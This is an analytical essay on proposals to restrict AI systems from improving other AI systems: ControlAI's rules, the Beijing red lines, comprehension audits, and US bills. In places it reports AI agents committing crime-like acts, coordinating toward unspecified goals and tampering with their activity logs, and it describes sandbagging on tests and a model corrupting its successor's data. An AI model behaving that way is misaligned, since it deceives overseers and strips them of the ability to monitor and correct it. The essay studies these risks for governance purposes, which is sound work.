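The definition depends heavily on the words "AI system". Before a large training run, researchers use mathematical optimisation to fit a curve to the results of small runs, then use the curve to predict the result of the large one. That curve may influence the next model more than any single piece of code. Hardly anyone would call a curve with a handful of parameters an AI system, but a network with a few thousand might be one, and the found-system test doesn't distinguish between them.

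### The dispute of October 2024

Critics objected to the rule within the month. One, who said he held his view only semi-weakly, thought three of ControlAI's conditions were or might be reasonable, but considered the rule against AIs improving AIs extreme. He doubted the rule added much safety. He thought the prospect of an accidental explosion of capabilities was fairly controversial, and that there were better ways to stop malicious developers than taking tools from everyone.

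He also predicted that the boundary between major and minor contributions would be either far too restrictive to implement or far too weak to be useful. His example was a short function that tries out different training settings and records which work best. He would call such a function trivial, and many programmers now have an AI draft this sort of code and then edit it. They could write it without help, only more slowly, so it is unclear when saving time becomes a major contribution. He added that AI companies would fight any rule that interfered so directly with their research.

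ControlAI replied that the found-system definition answered the complaint about cost, because the measure would apply to "a very small subset of all AI activities" and leave most innocuous software untouched. Another reader then asked whether the definition covered nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, since developers find the numbers inside all of them by optimisation. If it did, the reader wrote, the rule was still fairly onerous.

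This reader is right about the definition. Miotti offers ChatGPT as a typical found system, and every large language model is one. But a rule about found systems doesn't forbid every use of them, and ChatGPT could still draft letters, summarise contracts and write payroll software. ControlAI's reply is therefore fair for the economy as a whole, where only a small share of AI use goes into improving other AI systems. It doesn't address the critic's worry, which was about the burden on AI developers. They want to use the best language models, which are all found systems, to help them work on their next models, which are found systems too. Inside a frontier developer, the definition exempts almost nothing that matters, and the ban's reach depends on what "major" means.

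One side of the critic's dilemma, that the rule might be too weak, seems wrong, at least on Miotti's interpretation. If the rule clearly bans considerable help from GPT-4 in developing GPT-5, it would forbid a large part of what Anthropic and OpenAI do today. Miotti knew he was targeting existing practice. He told the Future of Life Institute that both companies already used their current systems to speed up engineers working on future ones, even though, as he recalled, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had once said the company would never pursue recursive self-improvement.

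The critic's objection about vagueness was stronger. Judges do clarify words like "major" over time, as Miotti expects, and laws often rely on such words, but an AI developer would need to know before a training run whether it was allowed. Guessing wrong would also do more harm now. When the two sides were arguing, AI agents still needed substantial guidance, and a company that gave them up would have lost some convenience, but by 2026 agents were writing most of Anthropic's code.

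He also predicted that the rule would be too unpopular to pass, but opposition from companies isn't enough to establish that, since legislatures do regulate industries that object. He preferred a plan that required less of developers and relied more on evaluations of whether people could keep control of a model. Such a plan would be easier to pass, but it would let the feedback loop continue, and whether that is acceptable depends on how likely one thinks an intelligence explosion is.

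Another reader raised a problem for the whole plan. Monitoring large data centres won't easily stop algorithmic progress, because it can happen outside them. This supports ControlAI's view that compute limits are insufficient, but it also suggests that the rule would be hardest to enforce where it was most needed.

In June 2025 Apart Research, which organises short research competitions, ran a "red-teaming" sprint in which participants looked for weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* preserves the summary of one entry, by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who reviewed each of the plan's six policies. He rewrote definitions he found vague and judged the policies on AI capabilities to be technically unsound. He also argued that the licensing scheme was unfair, that states had too little reason to join the proposed treaty, and that the plan did not prepare for rare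 disasters.

This was one person's competition entry, and its summary doesn't single out the found-system definition, so it adds only a little to the case against that definition. Its proposals go in the opposite direction from those of the 2024 critic. Giftson wanted oversight to start with chip manufacturing and proposed a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them had caught up. Even then, he wrote, nobody could guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. A reviewer praised the entry for raising sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. If models can do that, capability tests are less trustworthy, and there is more reason to restrict how developers build models.

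### From a plan to a policy brief

ControlAI turned the plan into a lobbying campaign in 2025. Its *Direct Institutional Plan* proposes designing policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then briefing everyone involved in making law and asking them to take a position. It calls for governments to prohibit automated AI research and hacking as precursors of superintelligence. ControlAI also drafted bills for Britain and the United States.

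The campaign began with a trial in Britain. In less than three months, more than 20 parliamentarians from several parties publicly supported it, over a third of those ControlAI had briefed. This is some evidence against the prediction that such ideas could find no political support. But the parliamentarians endorsed binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and recognised a risk of extinction, which someone can do without wanting to stop engineers from using Claude.

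ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for governments in general, sets out the policy. It would turn national AI safety institutes, which mostly study and advise, into regulators that issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and would have to present plans for reducing risk, including how it would shut down a dangerous system. Data centres and cloud providers able to perform more than 10^17 operations per second would need a compute licence, requiring them to track their hardware and identify their customers.

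The threshold for data centres is fairly low. A facility at the threshold would take a little over three years of continuous operation to reach 10^25 operations. The compute licence would therefore cover many facilities that could not train a model of that size in a practical amount of time, and it would give a regulator some view of the smaller experiments on which algorithmic progress depends.

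The third kind, an application licence, is for people who build on an already licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless their changes significantly increased what the model could do. This matters for AI research automation because developers can improve a model considerably after the main training run.

Four prohibitions accompany the licences and follow the four conditions of *A Narrow Path*. They apply to every AI system, including those too small to need a licence, and a licence gives no exemption from them. So a university group that let an AI agent run experiments on a modest model could violate one without ever having dealt with the regulator. According to ControlAI, the regulator could revoke a violator's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue it criminally. The British version of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would give the powers over licences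 and prohibitions to the UK's AI Security Institute, but it leaves out the sentence on sanctions.

The wording of the rule changed in both versions. The brief would stop AI systems from improving or developing others, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The word "particularly" emphasizes found systems but no longer limits the rule to them, so hand-written AI systems now seem to be covered too. It is unclear whether "those" refers to the systems doing the improving or the systems being improved. The brief also drops the requirement of a major role. Read literally, it would forbid Copilot from correcting a typo in a training program, which *A Narrow Path* expressly allowed.

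Elsewhere, the same brief lists "autonomous self-improvement" among dangerous capabilities, a far narrower description. The Direct Institutional Plan's "automated AI research" probably lies somewhere between the two. Shorthand is normal in a policy brief, but ControlAI uses both of the brief's descriptions for a single proposal, and a ban on autonomous self-improvement would be a very different law from a ban on AI systems developing AI systems.

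The campaign material also treats AI research as a capability of the model, whereas *A Narrow Path* focused on the role a model plays. ControlAI proposes that companies demonstrate, before running an AI system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. This is conceivable for biological weapons, where Miotti suggested that a developer might show that a model had not been trained on any chemical data. A similar approach would not work for AI research, which is mostly ordinary programming. To keep a model from writing training code, a developer would have to leave out so much training data that the model could hardly program at all. The alternative is to control who uses the model and for what, which would require the company selling it to know whether its customers were building AI systems of their own.

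### Limits without a rule on self-improvement

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, shares ControlAI's fear of a runaway but proposes a different way to prevent it. He writes that AI is contributing more and more to its own improvement. Once AI systems match human researchers at AI research, he expects progress to accelerate, probably into a runaway, and he suggests that this has arguably begun. (Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 calculations indicate that it had not.) Yet none of the four measures in the essay's executive summary forbids AI systems from improving AI systems.

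Aguirre starts with an accounting system for compute, so that governments know how much goes into training and running AI. He would then set hard caps on training compute, to keep models from becoming too powerful, and on operating compute, to keep them from running too fast. Legal requirements and security features built into the chips would enforce the caps. He thinks this is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware.

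The cap on operation matters most for AI research automation. Chan and colleagues based their estimate of 20 million AI researchers at OpenAI on the company's computing power. A cap on everything a developer ran at once would directly limit the size of that workforce, without anyone having to decide who wrote which piece of code. If the cap applied to each system separately, a developer could run many copies just below the limit, so it would limit the workforce much less.

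As Miotti pointed out, caps lose force as algorithms improve and get more from each operation. Aguirre anticipates this, and his scheme would let an international agency adjust the limits to compensate. But the agency would first have to notice the improvements, and AI companies have good reasons to keep them secret. A strict rule against automating AI research would slow the weakening of the caps, so the two proposals would work better together than either would alone.

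The caps would disrupt a developer's daily work less, because engineers could use AI for any task, including work on the next model, as long as they stayed below the limits. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre predicts that the AI industry would remain enormous, with companies putting their resources into making smaller systems better, more diverse and more specialised. He also expects smaller models to need huge amounts of specialised hardware. But making smaller systems better is the kind of algorithmic progress that makes a cap less effective over time, and Aguirre would leave companies free to use AI for it.

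His other two measures are liability and tiered, licensing-style regulation. The most capable systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and control before anyone could develop or deploy them. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Safe harbours, or exemptions from that liability, would reward developers of more limited and controllable systems.

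A system must combine all three properties, and this may leave a gap. An AI system that was excellent at AI research and poor at everything else would be autonomous and intelligent but not general, yet its narrow abilities would be enough for the feedback loop. It might count as what Aguirre calls Tool AI, the powerful but limited kind that he wants companies to build. However, he requires tools to be as controllable as they are capable, and a system that ran its own research programme would have trouble meeting that condition. His criteria also treat an assistant that waits for an engineer's instructions very differently from an agent that plans its own experiments, whereas the found-system definition puts both in the same category.

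## Defining the ban by degree of human control

A ban could also distinguish between an assistant that waits for an engineer's instructions and an agent that plans its own experiments. ControlAI's criterion was whether people had written an AI system or produced it by training. A ban could instead depend on how much control people keep over the work AI systems do on other AI systems, and forbid only work done without human direction or approval. Frontier developers could still use language models to write most of their training code, so this ban would restrict them much less than ControlAI's. But control comes in degrees, as contributions do, and in its weakest form a person only clicks a button.

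### The Beijing red line and its successors

The best-known version comes from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The participants agreed on several "red lines", limits that AI developers should never cross. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

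This red line requires people to assist in the improvement as well as approve it, so a company whose chief scientist signed off on whatever an AI system proposed would arguably still be in breach. It also applies to what a system is able to do, even if it never does it. ControlAI's campaign material had difficulty with the same point.

The word "itself" is also unclear. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. A language model that writes training code for its successor does not change itself, so its developer could claim not to have crossed the red line. The Beijing signatories closed this gap by extending the red line to the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

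The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 public figures signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 but left the choice to them. The organisers' examples included a ban on AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. This is close to the Beijing wording but omits its requirement of human assistance.

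In September 2026 Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, called for a ban on fully autonomous RSI. According to the Pakistani broadcaster BOL News, he argued that AI systems should not independently develop more capable successors if doing so could push them beyond meaningful human oversight. In his post of 11 September, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he describes incidents that worry him, such as the Hugging Face attack, in which AI agents did things that would be crimes if a person did them and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

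In an AFP interview published in The Straits Times as *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, he compared the challenge to nuclear weapons and said the world should govern AI through "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards". He added that society needs time to put these in place.

According to BOL News, OpenAI has said that fully autonomous RSI isn't happening today, and Anthropic has said its systems can't yet build their own successors independently. A ban on fully autonomous RSI would therefore do nothing about the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. The qualification about meaningful oversight could weaken the ban further, since a developer with a fully automated research system could argue that its monitoring was good enough.

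Others want to restrict what companies already do. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) is the Future of Life Institute's response to a joint statement by heads of state on control of frontier AI. The title implies that companies already use RSI, so it relies on the broader meaning of the term, which includes work that people direct.

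### Closed and open loops

An earlier proposal defines the ban using a distinction from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how systems regulate themselves. A toaster on a timer is an open-loop system because it runs for a set time however brown the bread gets. A thermostat is a closed-loop system because it measures the effect of its heating and adjusts.

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, applies this to AI. An open-loop AI system may be very good at its task, but someone else has to improve it, and that person can exercise judgement each time. A closed-loop system can see how well it is doing and improve without anyone's help. The essay proposes restricting AI that can modify its own behaviour without a training process that has a person in the loop. This would probably be a moratorium on autonomous systems without human involvement,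 especially those that improve themselves or train other AI systems.

The author then lists problems with the idea, first conceding that "No system is truly open-loop." Every system is part of the physical world, so nobody can guarantee that its outputs won't feed back into its inputs. Engineers can at most build a system that ignores weak and unexpected signals. A language model with frozen parameters looks open-loop, but it becomes closed-loop if it keeps notes and acts on them later. A closed-loop system could also appear open-loop until it was too late to control it.

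Two other problems on the list matter most for AI research. First, anyone can make a closed loop by connecting open ones. If one model writes training code and another scores the results, neither is improving itself, but the pair may be. Second, people who improve an open-loop system form a closed loop with it, so the system can still become dangerous with their help. Anthropic's engineers and Claude form such a loop now. The essay's proposal would allow it because it includes people, which makes the proposal more attractive but also weaker.

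One commenter suggested a tighter definition of a closed loop, in which an evaluation of the system's output must come back to it as input. A chatbot that rereads its own earlier answers would not qualify, because it receives no evaluation of them. The definition fits AI research well, where the evaluation is often a benchmark score and the question is whether a person or an AI system uses it to decide on the next experiment.

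Another commenter pointed out that closed-loop AI is already widespread. Many factories have used control systems with neural networks since the mid-1990s, and self-driving cars and advanced heating systems work the same way. Engineers keep these systems safe by limiting how far and how fast they can adjust things. A regulator could do something similar, for instance by letting an agent tune a few training settings within a fixed range and requiring a person for anything outside it. This seems more promising to me than it would to a company, because the large gains probably lie outside any range a regulator would consider safe.

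The author guesses that a moratorium would make the world "perhaps" 20% safer, but doesn't explain how they reached that figure. When a reader objected that the proposal gained safety by crippling capabilities, the author agreed and replied that most AI safety policies do the same.

### What a human share does to speed

Anthony Aguirre told CityNews that the amount of human involvement matters because AI works much faster than people, so research speeds up as AI does more of it. If people must keep doing part of the work at their old speed, that part limits how fast the whole can go.

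Let h be the share of the work, measured in the time it took before automation, that people still have to do at unchanged speed. AI does the rest s times as fast. The overall speed-up is then

$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

As s grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/h without reaching it. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, which describes how the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits the gain from adding processors.

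If people keep 20% of the work, AI can make the work as a whole at most 5 times as fast. AI that does the remaining 80% ten times as fast as people would make the whole 3.6 times as fast, and AI that does it a hundred times as fast would make the whole 4.8 times as fast. If people keep 5%, the limit is 20 times, and the same two AI systems would reach 6.9 and 16.8 times. The tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation is impossible as long as people keep more than a tenth of the work.

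These ceilings still allow fast progress. At five times the old speed, a year of progress takes about ten weeks, and at twenty times it takes 18 days. Limiting progress to twice the old speed would require reserving half the work for people. A fixed human share does prevent runaway acceleration, because the pace levels off however good the AI systems become.

The formula also helps explain Anthropic's figures. Its employees estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive, while METR estimated that models were improving about 1.9 times as fast. Both could be roughly right if AI made 52% of the work twelve times as fast and left the other 48% unchanged. That 48% could include time spent waiting for experiments to finish as well as human work. The 26% of research that Claude "leads" could not explain METR's figure by itself. Even if that share referred to working time and Claude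 did it instantly, the work would be only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the gain presumably comes from the larger share of work that people and AI do together.

A law that used h would have to specify what it is a share of. A share of the code wouldn't work, because people could write whichever fifth took the least time. A share of the hours a project would have taken without AI gives the right ceiling, but somebody would have to estimate those hours, and the estimate would become less reliable each year as fewer people remember doing the work by hand.

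A developer could also raise the limit on the speed-up by hiring more people. If twice as many people can divide the human part, it takes half as long. Letting AI agents continue while people review earlier results is less of a loophole, because it can bring the speed-up closer to 1/h but not past it. None of the proposals from the Beijing red line to Bengio's ban sets a minimum human share. The Beijing requirement of human assistance comes closest, since it implies that h is above zero.

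### How approval becomes a formality

Approval takes much less time than assistance. If approving AI's work takes 1% of the time that doing it used to take, the limit on the speedup rises to 100 times, which hardly restrains anyone. A rule that requires only approval therefore doesn't guarantee a slower pace, but it could still protect oversight if the people approving the work understand it.

Developers have strong reasons to let that knowledge lapse. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a professor in China says that people would become the bottleneck once AI could run whole research cycles, and that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck if its staff can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it.

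*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects signs that this is already happening. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code now. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, has placed Anthropic at a stage of AI adoption where people step in only when something looks wrong. In his next stage, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once and Claude starts most of them.

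These are a few individuals' remarks, so Bodkin and colleagues also looked for a pattern in public data. They studied code changes in AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Another person formally reviewed about 80% of ordinary contributors' changes that showed no sign of AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. But by June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level for changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for changes with such signs.

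So reviewers kept approving changes while discussing them less, roughly as one would expect if approval were becoming a formality. But they may also comment less because the code is better, or because AI produces long stretches of routine code that need little comment. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive" of reduced attention and acknowledge that open-source projects differ from the private work of frontier developers. Their method also misses much AI use, so some of the supposedly human changes probably came from AI.

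Willing reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging than those who learned without it. On average, they didn't finish significantly faster.

Bodkin and colleagues conclude that a person's approval is meaningless if they don't understand what they are approving. That may be slightly too strong, since someone who doesn't understand a training run can still refuse to start it, and a company can hold that person responsible. But the conclusion seems right for the Beijing red line, whose signatories presumably wanted people to be able to catch a bad improvement.

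### Why researchers doubt red lines

A March 2026 paper by Field and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on what AI researchers think of such rules. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven by searching for people who had written relevant papers, eight through workshops at two major AI conferences, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Eleven were current or former research scientists at frontier developers, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

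Twenty of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, participants said it would amplify every other AI risk, and in 17 they worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two participants clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, although participants in 16 interviews expressed some scepticism about explosive growth, mostly for technical reasons such as limited computing power.

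Despite so much concern, the participants were split on whether to support a red line. Field and colleagues asked about red lines in general and, in an optional question, about a treaty under which AI systems should not copy or improve themselves autonomously. They also brought up the Beijing wording when it was relevant.

Even supporters of red lines saw problems, among them how to specify the lines. A benchmark threshold is easy to check but may have little to do with an intelligence explosion, while "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger well but is very hard to measure. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. The example of compilers came up here as well, because if a compiler optimisation might count as self-improvement, it is hard to say what wouldn't.

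Participants also doubted that anyone could verify compliance. A researcher at a frontier developer expected "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would need authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Logs and inspections might help, but a rule about human control is harder to check than one about computing power, because much of what it regulates is people's thinking.

The remaining doubt was about timing, since a red line that comes too early blocks useful work and one that comes too late is useless. A researcher at a frontier developer thought that AI might reach whatever threshold people chose and that this would turn out to be "just like not that big of a deal". Another participant, who had left a frontier developer, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The crudeness of red lines is an argument for them as well as against them,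 because a crude rule is hard to argue around.

Many sceptics preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a company had automated its research and more outside visibility into internal deployment. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all participants favoured such measures, but in the body of the paper they count five who clearly preferred them to rigid thresholds. Most participants therefore probably either wanted transparency in addition to red lines or chose it as a safer answer to give.

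The sample was small, and the 14% of invitees who accepted were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. One person developed the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place before Anthropic published any figure for AI-led research, and participants who thought the question premature might answer differently now.

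Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. If they are right, choosing what to work on will be the last part of research that people hand over to AI. That choice takes few hours, so a rule based on working time would give it little weight, even though it may be where human control matters most.

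### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits in October 2026 to make human control specific enough to check. An independent auditor would pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it, in a meeting like the oral defence of a doctoral thesis. It wouldn't matter how much of the work AI did, but if the people responsible couldn't explain it, the research would have to stop until they could.

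Each audit examines one "contribution", which might be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, and may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Auditors prepare without telling the team, then give short notice of a meeting so that nobody has time to study for it. The meeting might last up to ninety minutes. The contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to analyse it or to answer questions. Someone on the team must know each important aspect of the contribution, but no one person has to know them all.

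Contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behavior and the process they followed, including why they made the main decisions. They need only good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results. They don't have to explain a trained model's behavior beyond what the field generally understands, because otherwise no one would pass an audit.

Auditors grade each contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. If a contribution fails, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on it, including for internal use. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline, because people who fear for their jobs would have more reason to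 hide what they don't know.

The audits work by sampling. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Such audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at catching a single bad change. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing suspicious cases, such as large changes with little sign of human review.

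The audits would do less against a misaligned system that set out to corrupt its successor. A team might explain a dataset's design well without knowing that an AI system had planted a few harmful examples in it. The audit wouldn't reveal the problem either, because nobody has to explain the inner workings of the resulting model. Bodkin and colleagues present the audits as an early warning and a brake, for use alongside technical methods for controlling AI agents, and don't claim that they make automated research safe.

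Audits would also set a minimum for the human share of the work, because understanding takes time. If people need an hour to understand what would once have taken them ten hours to do, h is 10% and research can't go more than ten times as fast without more people. Because this limit would slow companies that are competing with each other, Bodkin and colleagues expect pressure to weaken the audits, and they think mandatory external audits would be the strongest protection. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to admit embedded evaluators, independent reviewers who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

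Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a frontier developer. The proposed pilot would involve at least 22 audits over about three months and take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. It would test whether two auditors who grade separately reach the same verdict, which is important if a grade can halt a release. A pilot with no failures would be hard to interpret, because the staff might understand their work or the audit might fail to detect when they don't.

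### Five cases

A ban based on human control forbids different activities depending on which version a legislature adopts. The table applies three versions to five activities in an AI laboratory. The verdicts are interpretations of the wording, and a court might disagree. Grading by a model, which ControlAI's found-system definition probably forbids, is lawful under all three as long as people designed the procedure and understand it. The last activity is the hardest to classify when a manager approves the model's choice without being able to judge it. In that case, a ban on fully autonomous RSI might not apply, and whether the Beijing red line applies would depend on the meaning of "assistance".

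| Activity | Ban on fully autonomous RSI | Beijing red line (approval and assistance) | Comprehension audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete suggests the next line of a training script, and an engineer accepts or rejects it | Lawful | Lawful | Pass, if the engineer can explain the script |
| An agent rewrites training code to run faster, and an engineer reviews and merges the change | Lawful | Lawful, if careful review counts as assistance | Pass, if the engineer can explain how the new code works and where it might fail |
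| A model grades another model's answers, and a training program uses the grades to adjust that model | Lawful | Probably lawful, since people set up the procedure, though nobody approves each grade | Pass, if the team can explain the design; nobody has to explain why the grading model scores as it does |
| An agent runs hundreds of experiments overnight and recommends the best training settings | Lawful, if a person set the goal and decides what to do with the result | Unclear, because people approve the project but do little of the work | Failure, if the researchers can't say how the agent reached its result |
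| A model chooses the next training recipe and starts the run | Forbidden, though a manager's routine approval might make it lawful | Forbidden, and approval without assistance would not be enough | Failure, unless people can justify the recipe without help from AI |

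## Licences, temporary bans and waiting periods

A law could also allow AI systems to improve other AI systems only after an official approves the work, a regulator writes safety rules, or a set time passes after a new model finishes training. Members of Congress proposed two plans of this kind in September 2026, and the head of Anthropic proposed another at the end of November.

The plans differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. Under a temporary ban or a licence requirement, the work stays illegal until an official acts, so an understaffed agency delays developers. Under a waiting period, the work becomes legal when the time runs out, so an understaffed agency misses its chance to examine the model.

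### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

In late September, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a summary of the bill that Khanna gave to CNBC. He had not yet introduced the bill, and The Next Web, which published the article, had not seen it. The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity.

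The guardrails would presumably be general rules, while approval seems to apply to particular activities. Developers would therefore still need permission after the rules took effect, and the temporary ban would become a licensing system. The length of the ban would depend on how quickly Congress funded the agency and the agency wrote its rules. Companies that wanted to automate their research would have equally good reasons to help the agency get started and to lobby for weak rules.

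What the ban covers depends on whether "recursively self-improve" has its broad or narrow meaning. Anthropic would have to stop much of its work on the day the law took effect if any AI contribution to a better model counts, but it wouldn't have to change anything if only fully autonomous self-improvement counts. The words "on their own" in Stan's account would support the narrow meaning, but they may describe only models that change their objectives and controls.

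The new agency would also license the training and deployment of models, focusing on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would audit frontier models, regulate the advanced chips that the companies use, and set standards for kill switches and air gaps (the physical separation of computers from outside networks). Independent auditors inside each company would report to the agency.

A training licence regulates the automation of AI research only indirectly. The agency could ask how much of the training code came from an AI system, but it would do so just before a large run, when most of the research is over. A deployment licence would regulate this automation directly if "deployment" included a developer's internal use of a new model. If the word covered only release to customers, a company could use the model for months to help develop its successor without a deployment licence.

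The insurance requirement has this gap too. AI companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing models, so a model that never left the company would apparently need none. Insurance might still affect research, because an insurer could ask how a company built the model it wanted to release, and charge more if nobody there could explain it. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are none for an intelligence explosion.

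Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would those who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity. The offence of disabling logs matters most for automated research, because people use logs to find out what hundreds of agents did overnight. But it applies to employees, and in the Hugging Face attack OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the transcripts of their activity. It isn't obvious that anyone at the company would have committed this offence.

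Khanna said he based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, not on what AI executives had asked for. The nonprofits included METR, the group that assessed Anthropic's acceleration.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a broader bill on 3 September. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has established safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's Senate office. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that the regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency.

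Sanders and Casar's bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government.

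The first definition is easier to meet than most, which require AI to surpass people in nearly all domains. A prosecutor might argue that the best current models already match people across a broad range of tasks. Their developers could cite counterexamples, such as the debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete and GPT-6 fails.

The permanent ban concerns what a finished system can do, so it restricts the automation of AI research only in marginal cases. A system that excelled at AI research but was poor at everything else would not match people across a broad range of tasks, so a company could lawfully use it until it produced a system that did. Under the wording about easy modification, however, the research system itself would arguably be illegal if a few weeks of fine-tuning would turn it into a general one.

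The pause covers AI research automation more directly, because it stops advanced AI development whether people or AI systems do the work. Nobody would have to find out whether an engineer or an agent wrote the training code, the question that makes ControlAI's rule so hard to apply. The drawback is that the pause also stops human researchers, which makes it a general halt that includes a ban on using AI to improve AI.

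Someone would still have to decide what counts as "advanced". The usual test is training compute, and ControlAI's training licence starts at 10^25 operations. If a pause used only that threshold, AI agents could keep running experiments below it. If algorithms kept getting about three times as efficient each year, a model trained with just under 10^25 operations at the end of a two-year pause would perform about as well as one trained with nine times as many at the start. Developers could also keep fine-tuning their existing models unless the pause covered that too.

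How the pause would end is also uncertain. Sanders and Casar would lift it once the regulator is running with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk reported that it would last until Congress establishes safety rules, which might take much longer. The plan to review models suggests that a licensing system would follow the pause, as under Khanna's plan.

According to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, the penalties would be comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Such penalties would probably deter companies from any work close to the legal limit. They also make the loose wording more worrying, because an engineer would need to know in advance whether someone could "easily" modify a model.

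### Prospects in Washington

Neither plan has become law. MeriTalk and Gizmodo reported that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 3 September, although Sanders's office called it "forthcoming" that day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors had not released the full text and that it was unclear how much support the bill would get. Casar was still promoting it at the end of November. If the current Congress ends without passing the bill, it will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it after the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

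Democrats will have a majority in the new Congress. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, an Italian news report, suggests that this could make an AI law more likely but notes that President Trump can veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which would require many Republican votes.

Trump's administration has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with leading AI companies, also relies on voluntary commitments. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, says that Trump has argued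 for lighter rules because China might catch up, and has warned that strict rules could slow American progress. That position is hard to reconcile with a compulsory licence.

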